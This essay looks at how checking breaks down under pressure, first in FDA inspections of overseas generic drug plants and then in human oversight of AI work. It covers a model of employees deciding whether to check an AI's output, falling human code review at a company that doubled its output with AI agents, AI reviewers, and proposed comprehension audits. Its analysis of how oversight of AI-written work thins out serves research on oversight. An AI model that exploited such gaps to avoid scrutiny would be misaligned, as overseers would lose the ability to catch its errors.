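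The FDA tried unannounced inspections in India in 2014, stopped in 2015, and later set aside $3.5 million to resume them in early 2022, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. In a working paper, Wright, Gray, Ball and Noh compared unannounced inspections from the recent pilot with earlier announced inspections of the same plants. Ball told the Senate that the odds of official action were nearly 250% higher without notice. By that estimate, a hypothetical plant with an 11% chance of official action with notice, matching the Alliance's 2024 figure, would have about a 30% chance without it.

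The comparison looks at the same plants on different dates. The pandemic delayed many routine inspections, and some plants may have become worse in the meantime. Earlier research by Gray, Anand and Siemsen found that inspections renewed attention to procedures but that the improvement faded, according to the Carlson School of Management. Part of the increase in India could therefore come from a longer gap between inspections.

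Still, the direction of the effect is easy to believe. The FDA said in 2025 that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign firms were warned in advance. That figure is not specific to drugs or to India, so it doesn't directly contradict the Alliance's figure. Advance notice makes an inspection less likely to detect problems and does little to reduce its cost.

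### How price competition reduces quality control

Inspections matter more for medicines than for most products because buyers have almost no other way to judge quality. A factory cannot test every tablet, because testing destroys the tablet, and a patient who gets worse rarely knows whether to blame the drug or the disease. Ball argued that pharmacists, insurers and patients therefore treat all approved generics as equally good and choose by price, which starts what Ball called a race to the bottom on costs.

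Suppose a factory can make a bottle of tablets for $2.00 without quality control or $2.30 with it. Buyers can't tell the difference, so they pay the same price for both. If the factory skips quality control, there is a 20% chance each year that inspectors notice and stop its sales for that year. If it keeps quality control, they never stop its sales.

When the drug is fairly new and sells for $5.00, the factory earns $2.70 per bottle with quality control. Without it, the factory would earn $3.00 in the years when it could sell, or $2.40 on average, so quality control pays. Once more competitors arrive and the price falls to $2.50, the factory earns 20 cents with quality control and an average of 40 cents without. In general, quality control pays when

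s × (P − c) > q,

where s is the chance that inspectors stop a factory that skips quality control, P is the price, c is the cost of a bottle without quality control, and q is the cost of quality control. In this example, the break-even price is $3.50. A lower price leaves the factory with less profit to lose, while quality control costs the same as before.

| Price per bottle | Chance that inspectors stop sales | Profit with quality control | Average profit without it | More profitable choice |
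|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 20% | $2.70 | $2.40 | Keep quality control |
| $5.00 | 7% | $2.70 | $2.79 | Skip it |
| $2.50 | 20% | $0.20 | $0.40 | Skip it |
| $2.20 | 20% | −$0.10 | $0.16 | Skip it |

At $2.20 a bottle, a factory loses money unless it skips quality control. A careful factory must therefore cut quality control too or leave the market, unless buyers can recognize it and pay it more. If skipping quality control caused an average of $1 of harm to patients per bottle, the harm would outweigh the 30-cent saving, but a factory that refused to skip it would still go out of business.

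Advance notice of inspections makes this worse. Suppose inspectors had a 20% chance of stopping a careless factory without notice and a 7% chance with it, which is close to the difference in odds in the Indian pilot. The break-even price would rise from $3.50 to about $6.30, and the hypothetical factory would skip quality control even on the newer, more expensive drug.

The example fits the finding that only older generics had more adverse events, because those drugs tend to be cheaper and face more competition. But quality that fades with time since approval would produce the same pattern. Actual markets also seem less bleak than the example. Valisure, a laboratory that sells drug testing, worked with the US military's medical university to examine 25 drugs from 359 suppliers. *Poisoned Pills*, by Valisure co-founder Clark-Joseph (2026), reports that the laboratory rated 72% of suppliers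 green for low risk and 15% red, and found no correlation between price and quality. The lack of correlation makes sense if buyers can't see quality, but most suppliers seem to have maintained acceptable quality anyway.

### Unannounced visits, labels and independent tests

On May 6, 2025, the FDA announced it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, according to Sidley's *U.S. FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025). RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that an FDA official later said the agency had made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before.

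Surprise inspections have little effect on a factory that doesn't expect to be inspected. An article by Schulman and Kellermann in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which Clark-Joseph attached to the testimony, cites a 2022 government finding that the FDA had not inspected 61% of foreign plants in the previous five years. The FDA (2026) acknowledged that limited resources and growing travel demands can restrict how many inspections it conducts.

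Ball's first recommendation was to show buyers both where a drug was made and how good it is. The Alliance says that nearly every generic pack sold in the US already carries the manufacturer's full address, but a pharmacist can learn little from an address about how well the factory works. Ball and colleagues tested different labels on thousands of consumers and pharmacists. When they showed only the country, people strongly preferred American drugs to Chinese and Indian ones. When they added a quality rating, people preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American one. Naming only the country would therefore lead buyers to choose drugs from bad American factories over drugs from good Indian ones. The experiment measured choices made on a screen, however, and insurers and large purchasing groups make many of the actual buying decisions.

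The Clear Labels Act, a bill before the US Senate, would have put a code for the factory on each label. Buyers could have used the code to tell good plants from bad ones in the same country. *A Clear Watering Down* (Roy, 2026) reports that lawmakers removed the code before a vote in September 2026, along with a one-year deadline for the new rules to take effect.

Independent testing lets a buyer judge a drug without knowing anything about the factory. Schulman and Kellermann point out that official laboratories in Europe can sample a drug for testing at any time, while the FDA does not routinely test generics. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, buys certain generics only if an independent laboratory has certified them. In June 2026, Clark-Joseph told senators that two members of Congress planned a bill requiring the military to use quality scores when buying drugs.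 Valisure would probably gain business from such a law, but its results suggest that buyers could often get better drugs without paying more.

Finding a bad factory is only useful if buyers can manage without it. An Indian plant owned by Intas, one of only two suppliers of the cancer drug cisplatin to the United States, failed an inspection in 2023, and a shortage lasting months followed. According to Schulman and Kellermann, earlier shortages had led the FDA to put avoiding shortages ahead of safety, and it sometimes let banned plants keep exporting scarce drugs. Clark-Joseph cites a study, co-written by Valisure's other co-founder, that found no change in prices or volumes when manufacturers recalled contaminated blood pressure drugs. Cleaner versions of those drugs were still on the market, so they are a poor guide to what would happen with a drug like cisplatin.

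## A model of the employee who decides whether to check an AI's work

An employee often decides whether to check an AI's work, whereas the break-even rule treats the organization as a single decision-maker. That employee does all the work of checking but bears only part of the loss from an error. The employer can see whether a report arrived on time, but usually not whether anyone checked it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to check an AI's work. The employee is rational, knows exactly how accurate the AI is and has no bias in its favor. Even so, the choice that is best for the employee can leave the employer worse off than without the AI.

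### The employee's choice

For each task, the employee chooses the chance x of giving it to the AI and the effort s to put into checking the AI's answer. Working alone, the employee gets the task right with probability w, which takes C in time and effort. The AI's error rate is p, and the employee's chance d of catching an error rises with s. An employee who finds an error redoes the task from scratch.

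A task can therefore turn out right because the employee did it well, because the AI did it well, or because the employee caught the AI's error and then did the task well. Adding these up gives

success = (1 − x) × w + x × (1 − p + p × d × w).

If using the AI costs nothing and checking costs s, the employee's expected cost is

cost = (1 − x) × C + x × (s + p × d × C).

In the paper's default example, the employee gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so the difference between them is worth 14. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, a difference of 26, and bears only 30% of the employee's costs, for instance by paying more for a heavier workload. Their payoffs are

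employee = 14 × success − 6 − cost

employer = 26 × success − 12 − 0.3 × cost.

The units are arbitrary, and Huang and colleagues picked the values to make the effects visible. The hypothetical results below show how the mechanism works but don't measure its size in any real office.

Both payoffs are linear in x, so the employee's best choice is all or none, as with Deming's parts. A tiny change in the employee's skill or in the AI can switch the best choice from one to the other, so someone who did every task by hand may start delegating all of them, with or without checks.

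The change from not checking to checking is more gradual. In the default example, an employee just skilled enough for checking to be worthwhile puts in almost no effort, then more as their skill rises. Huang and colleagues found that checking effort also jumps at this point if a little effort catches almost nothing, as when a reviewer has to read a long source before spotting any mistake in a summary of it.

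### When the employee checks

Suppose a hypothetical employee gets 75% of tasks right and doing one costs 2.5. The employee finds a share d = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where α is skill at finding errors and s is effort, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At full effort, an employee with a skill of 0.1 finds 17% of the errors, and one with a skill of 1 finds 67%.

Finding an error gives the employee a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, worth 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, but redoing the task costs 2.5. The net value is 8, so checking is worth 8 × p × d − s. The first small amount of effort raises d by 2α per unit and costs 1 per unit. The employee therefore checks only if 16 × p × α is greater than 1, which means

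α > 1/(16p).

With an AI that is 65% accurate, p is 0.35 and the employee checks only if their skill, α, exceeds 0.179. At 90% accuracy, p is 0.10 and the threshold rises to 0.625. Employees whose skill falls between these two thresholds check the less accurate AI's work but not the more accurate one's.

The employer would set the threshold far lower, because it has more to lose from a failure and bears less of the burden of checking. The same calculation with the employer's payoff gives a skill threshold of 0.023 with the weaker AI and 0.08 with the better one, above which anyone who delegates should check the work.

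The table shows what employees with different skills do when the AI is 65% accurate. Each employee chooses the effort that is best for them.

| Hypothetical employee | Best choice | Tasks done right | Employee's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | Do the task | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Skill 0.1 | Delegate, no check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Skill 0.3 | Delegate and check | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
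| Skill 0.5 | Delegate and check | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Skill 1.0 | Delegate and check | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The employee who is weakest at checking gives up ten percentage points of accuracy, which costs them 1.4, to avoid work that costs them 2.5. This employee would delegate without checking to any AI up to 18 points less accurate than a person. The employer saves only 0.75 on each task, so it would accept a loss of no more than 3 points.

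### Who gains and who loses

In this example, the employer gains from AI only if the employee's checking skill exceeds about 0.37. Employees with skill between 0.18 and 0.37 do check, but not enough to make up for the AI's lower accuracy.

AI can also reverse the ranking of employees, because speed at a task matters less once the AI does it. Huang and colleagues set a minimum standard of 6.4 for the employer's payoff. A slow employee, for whom a task costs 4, gives the employer 6.3 without AI, just short of the standard, but 6.9 with it if their checking skill is 0.5. The faster employee in the table meets the standard without AI but gives the employer only 4.9 with it if their checking skill is 0.1.

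A more accurate AI can lower the employer's payoff if employees start delegating to it before it is accurate enough to benefit the employer. In one example, an employee has little checking skill and loses only 1 unit of payoff by doing a task. When the AI is 65% accurate, this employee works alone, and the employer gets 7.2. At 70%, delegating becomes worthwhile for the employee, who does not check the AI's work, and the employer gets 6.2. The employer's payoff returns to 7.2 only once the AI is about 74% accurate. An AI that is 90% accurate is better for everyone, even if its work goes unchecked.

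Improving the employee's checking skill can cause the same problem. With a task cost of 1.25 and a skill of 0.25, the employee still slightly prefers working alone to delegating and checking, and the employer gets 7.1. At a skill of 0.26, the employee switches to delegating but catches only 23% of the AI's errors, and the employer gets 6.3. Training that raised skill only to 0.26 would therefore leave the employer worse off, while training that raised it to about 0.38 or more would leave the employer better off than at 0.25.

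Among people who already delegate and check, a better AI reduces undetected errors, but by less than its gain in accuracy suggests. If the AI's error rate halves from 35% to 17.5%, the employee with a skill of 0.5 checks less and catches 15% of errors instead of 40%, so the share of tasks with an undetected error falls only from 21% to 15%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) used a different detection curve and found that the undetected error rate doesn't fall at all until the AI is so accurate that the employee stops checking, and that until then a better AI only saves time.

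### What the employer can do about it

Huang and colleagues found that teaching employees to check the AI's work better is usually a cheaper way to meet the employer's standard than making them faster at the task. This assumes that a unit of either skill costs the same to teach, which nobody has established.

Paying for success is less reliable. If the employer gives the employee 1 unit of its benefit from each success, the employee with a skill of 0.3 checks a little more and gets 72% of tasks right instead of 71%. But the employer's payoff falls from 6.3 to 5.7, because it also pays the bonus on the many successes it would have had anyway. The bonus does help the employer when an employee is close to going back to doing the task by hand. For example, a weak checker for whom a task takes 1.45 units of effort would switch back, which raises the employer's payoff from 4.9 to 6.3.

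Huang and colleagues also let the employer choose a different bonus for each employee, and this version looks much better. But part of the gain is assumed, because they add a benefit to the employer that grows with the square of the bonus, to represent higher motivation.

Paying for checking works better if the employer can observe the checking. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the skill at which the employee starts to check from 0.179 to 0.143, or from 0.625 to 0.5 with the better AI. For the employee with a skill of 0.3, it raises the employer's payoff, net of the reward, from 6.3 to 6.6. But an employer can more easily observe time spent on a page than attention to it.

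Deadlines have the opposite effect. When Huang and colleagues limited the time or attention that employees in their model could spend on a task, some who would have worked alone no longer could. These employees were also poor at checking, so they delegated to the AI without checking its work.

Telling employees how accurate the AI is also matters, since those who overrate it delegate more and check less. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked drafts containing nine financial figures. When the reviewer was correctly told that 30% of drafts contained an error, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it 3%, wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, and a warning to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help. The reviewer also almost always followed an all-or-none rule, looking up either every figure or none in 96% of the reviews where it had the true error rate. This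 evidence comes from one AI model following costs written into its instructions, and people may well be less consistent.

### Limits of the model and its one data example

The model covers one employee doing one task. Checking skill is fixed, so it doesn't improve with practice or decline with disuse. The employee never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one, so the model leaves out the harm from false alarms. Huang and colleagues varied several other assumptions, including that tasks are equally hard and that an error means redoing the whole task, and still found harmful delegation each time.

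They illustrated the model with one clinician from a data set of chest X-ray readings. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone, the AI 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%. From these figures they estimated that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. Under the model, this clinician does best working alone.

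These percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate of checking skill depends on a difference of one case. Huang and colleagues had also excluded cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and they get the shorter time used in the model only by subtracting an estimate of time spent on data entry. They present the exercise as a way of connecting data to the model, not as a test of it, and the evidence is too weak to serve as one.

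### How hard checking is

The burden of checking, s, includes mental strain as well as time. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, attributes the strain to regaining authority over work that someone has partly handed to a machine but is still responsible for. People generally know when something they are writing is finished, but Feigh says in Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, that it is harder to know when to stop checking, because the checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

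Surveys suggest that AI lightens checking less than any other part of the work. In a Microsoft study covered by The Decoder's *GenAI turns knowledge workers from problem solvers to AI output verifiers*, AI reduced the effort of evaluation less than that of any other kind of thinking, and about 16% of respondents found evaluation harder than before. According to McGraw Hill's *Is AI Productivity Prompting Burnout?* (2026), a survey of about 1,500 workers in *Harvard Business Review* found that around one in seven had felt mental fatigue from juggling AI tools. Big Medium's *When Using AI Leads to Brain Fry* adds that close supervision of AI agents was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. People in demanding jobs may supervise more agents, so the survey can't establish that supervision caused the strain.

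More effort at checking would help only if people were good at finding errors, and experiments suggest many are not. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never ran the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they were finding the defects. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built a display that set out an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

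Help from a second AI can make people worse at catching errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* that the correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while overall accuracy barely changed because assistance helped when the AI was right. An employer that measured only overall accuracy would not notice the drop in corrections.

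Seeing the AI's answer can also make the employee's own judgment worse, an effect the model leaves out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced, so experience protected them only in part. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in a real clinic.

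### Whether accountability makes people check

In the model, accountability increases the employee's loss from a failure, so the employee checks more. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), staff of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria said they checked AI output especially when they would have to answer for it to someone outside the business. The economists Matthias Fahn and Jie Gong argue in the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026) that reviewers rewarded for speed will approve almost anything, and that those who bear no consequences will save their attention for something else. Their argument is plausible, but it is opinion, and the staff may have described their own checking too favorably.

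Experiments with financial incentives are less encouraging. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy seemed to help raters on harder items, but it didn't raise their overall accuracy or make them rely less on the AI when it was wrong.

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus for working independently. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, either by accepting the AI's answer or by working out their own. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, with no bonus, and accepted the AI's answer 51% of the time. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 3 if they had worked it out themselves, and accepted the AI's answer 13% of the time. The second group was slightly less accurate, at 63.2% compared with 64.3%. Some in this group admitted choosing to "solve" an image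 just to collect the bonus, even though they agreed with the AI.

A third group could earn a bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose to 65.3% overall, and from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people usually beat the AI. But these participants reported more mental load and finished about 24 images on average, compared with 25 in the group without a bonus, so they probably got slightly fewer right in total. Incentives changed how people worked far more than they improved the results, as one would expect if skill, and not only willingness, limits how many errors people find.

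Incentives based on accuracy also weaken as AI improves. A hypothetical employee with a skill of 0.3, for whom a task costs 2.5, checks a 65% accurate AI only once success is worth 9.7 more than failure. That difference has to be 26 at 90% accuracy and 226 at 99%. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. With the model's default values, an employer wouldn't want this employee to check a 99% accurate AI anyway. The paradox is a problem where failures are rare but very damaging.

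Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no payment based only on observed accuracy can avoid incentive collapse. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit. They propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus to workers who correct them. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants an error rather than how often the AI makes one. The employer must know the right answers to those tasks, and the planted errors must look like the AI's own, because a worker who can recognize them has no reason to check anything else.

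## A software company that doubled its output with AI

The employee in that model both delegates the task and decides whether to check the result. Software companies usually give these jobs to different people. A developer who wants to change a program submits the proposed change as a pull request. Colleagues review the changed lines and comment on anything that looks wrong, and the developer revises the code. Once a reviewer approves the change, someone merges it into the main version of the program.

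Code review has purposes besides catching errors. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists spreading knowledge, keeping a team aware of changes and sharing responsibility for the code. A company that reviews less also loses some of these benefits, which bug counts don't measure.

Code review leaves a dated record of who looked at each change and what they wrote, so researchers can measure how an organization's checking changes when code becomes easier to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements from a company that had ordered its engineers to double their output.

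### The order and its results

The company, which He and colleagues do not name, has several hundred engineers and sells software that other businesses use to support their customers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was fairly new, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

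They analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A simple comparison of AI users with other developers would have been misleading, because the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output after adopting AI with the same person's output before, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to remove company-wide trends. In simplified form, they estimated

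log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + β × (uses AI this month) + effect of the month,

where β shows how much a developer's output changes with AI. For this they kept the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

The company reached its target in April 2026, ten months after the order. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests that month, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Output barely changed when the company gave the order. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. He and colleagues, using their preferred method, attribute a 46% increase in output by April 2026 to AI and the rest of the doubling to changes that affected everyone.

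The size of this effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. Those methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. But productive developers may use AI more, which would exaggerate how much the gain grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not meeting the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But longer code is not necessarily more useful, and He and colleagues could not measure what the added code achieved.

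Monthly spending on Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is still less than the $25 that a 15-minute review would cost if a skilled developer's time cost a hypothetical $100 an hour.

### How the company kept up with reviewing

By the end of the period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

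The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Human reviewers continued to approve about half of all pull requests without commenting.

The table shows rough numbers based on applying these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests before the order.

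| What happened to the pull request | Before the order | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | About 65 | 1.7-fold |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | About 145 | 2.9-fold |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | About 100 | 9-fold |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |

People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share they commented on nearly halved. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. The number of faultless changes is unlikely to have doubled along with reviewers' load, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

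Human checking fell for all code, most of which an AI now wrote, but the company did not single out AI-written code for lighter checking. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. These also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

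Review delays show why the company accepted some changes without fully checking them. In 2025, the time from first commit (a saved piece of work) to merging rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of pull requests. It fell in 2026, but only because more changes skipped detailed human review. Among changes that still received detailed human review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours, compared with 63 before the growth in volume. Late in the period, the company also began accepting some changes based on AI review and automatic approval.

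### Whether the missing reviews mattered

Reverts, which are pull requests that cancel earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and the share for individual developers did not rise after they adopted AI. If the company had been merging much worse code, these shares should have risen. The number of reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds.

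He and colleagues also checked whether AI-authored changes needed more repairs. In the seven days after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes came from the author being more active rather than from worse code. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant at seven or fourteen days.

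This second test can't show whether dropping reviews did harm. It compares AI-authored changes with other changes made in the same months, and both were about equally likely to get a human review. If less review let more errors into both groups, the comparison would not detect the increase. The test also leaves out fixes by anyone other than the original author.

The revert rate may have stayed flat because the missing reviews were not worth their cost. Suppose a review costs $25 and catches half of all defects, and a defect costs the company $1,000. The break-even error rate is 25 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 5%. If automated review and testing had already brought the error rate below that, the company was right to skip the human review. The argument is stronger for reviews that ended in a quick approval, since a reviewer who barely reads the code catches very few defects.

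The other explanation is that most of the damage doesn't lead to a revert. Developers revert a change when it fails soon and visibly. A security hole can stay unnoticed for a year, and by the time someone finds an old defect, so much other code may depend on the change that developers fix the defect instead of reverting. Code that works but is hard to maintain never causes a revert.

Rapid growth also makes defects that surface slowly look rarer. If the company's pull request volume grew steadily, it rose by about 9% a month. A defect that took six months to surface would then be reverted in a month with about 65% more pull requests than the month it came from. Even if the rate of such defects never changed, reverts for them as a share of pull requests would look about 40% lower than in a company of constant size.

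Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6-fold with AI use, faster than total pull requests, which is a possible sign of hidden problems. These fixes may have repaired old defects that nobody had time for before, or new ones in AI-written code. Without the company's bug reports, He and colleagues could not tell which. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to count, but AI-authored changes were still more likely to be fixes when the comparison included only clearly titled changes.

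Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in summer 2026. Among those asked how review had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 40% said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often. In the same group, 47% said reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common, and 19% said they had become less common. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. These accounts rely on memory, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

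Even a perfect count of defects might have shown little change. Suppose, hypothetically, that 8% of pull requests contain a hidden defect, that a review with comments catches half of them, and that a silent approval catches none. Cutting the share of commented reviews from 39% to 21% would raise the undetected error rate only from 6.4% to 7.2%, because most changes got no detailed review even before the cut. If the automated reviewers independently caught just 15% of the defects they were shown, their wider use would cancel that increase. Experiments on AI checking test more directly whether AI reviewers do this well on the defects that matter.

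The flat revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, as He and colleagues conclude, but it can't show whether the company now checks too little. In my hypothetical case, the rate of hidden defects barely changes, but the number of these defects in use still grows about 3.5-fold because the company merges so much more code.

To tell the two explanations apart, the company would need to trace each serious bug and outage to the pull request that caused it and record what review that change had received. It would need to do this for a year or more, because some defects take a long time to surface. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, which would track the defect rate and the time to discovery by severity.

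Tracing alone could mislead, because a sensible company sends its riskiest changes to human reviewers, and those changes may cause more bugs despite the review. For a fairer test, the company could randomly pick some of the changes due to skip human review and give them to a careful reviewer. With the hypothetical costs above, human review would be worth its cost if the reviewer found a defect in more than 2.5% of them. The company could then compare later failures in the reviewed changes and in those that skipped review, which would also reveal defects the reviewer missed.

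### Human review in public projects

Many software projects develop their code publicly on the website GitHub, where anyone can count reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human review.

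That figure makes review look rarer than it was, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone had read and approved it. By that standard, about 79% of pull requests at the company that doubled its output would have counted as unreviewed in April 2026, and about 61% before the order. Within the same projects, Duma and colleagues found human involvement in 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. The low overall figure therefore depends more on which projects use agents than on how those projects treat agents' work.

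About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. People may be able to give such instructions without reading much of the agent's code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend from the company's. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% to near 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones. Developers may have merged agents' work unchecked while it was a novelty and then become more careful.

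But their results depend on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who had set the agent to work was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Treating the developer as the author seems safer for catching errors, since someone who misunderstood the task when writing the instructions may misunderstand it again when reading the result.

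Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories, mostly belonging to AI developers, and counted approvals without comment as reviews. People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. For pull requests with detectable AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower.

This gap almost disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of core contributors. Counting every pull request equally gives the busiest repositories the most weight, and the review rates for June 2026 were then 71.2% with AI and 78.8% without. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted by core contributors instead, the rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. A few very busy repositories with little review seem to account for the gap, so it is poor evidence that reviewers in general are more lenient with AI-written code.

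Human review fell most sharply among what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while their share of all merged changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. Merging that many changes suggests automation, perhaps with many agents at once, but the definition uses only volume, and nobody checked how much of the code an AI wrote. Among repositories that were active throughout, the review rate in June 2026 was 44%, so much of the decline came from newer or less active projects.

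Reviewers' comments per thousand lines also fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, even on changes with no detectable AI use. Some of those changes probably contained AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace. The fall is also partly due to longer changes, since a reviewer who writes two comments per pull request will write fewer per line as pull requests grow.

### How AI companies review their own code

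The companies that make coding agents also use them most heavily. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck in the company's work.

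According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". After the company introduced an AI reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The increase presumably comes from the AI's own comments, so it doesn't show that people were reading more closely. The AI reviewer cannot approve changes, so a person has to.

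InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as wrong. This suggests that false alarms are rare, if engineers reliably mark them, but it doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer misses. Anthropic also sells the tool, so it has a reason to choose flattering figures.

Requiring a person to approve every change guarantees little if that person doesn't read the changes. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also cite a post in which Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only by exception. These are individual accounts, and neither company has published figures on how well its staff understand the code they approve.

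Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for by having independent auditors question them while they have no AI help. No company has tried this yet. If those people failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they failed to understand 5%, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

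Some firms have dropped human review on purpose. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that people must not review code. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system, requires human review of every pull request. Neither rule comes with evidence of how it affects the number of defects.

### More code than finished software

Reviewing less lets a company merge more code, but its releases and the use of its software may not grow as much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all the tools they studied, developers made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and issued 30% more releases (finished versions for users). In four large app stores,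 the number of new apps grew but their total use did not.

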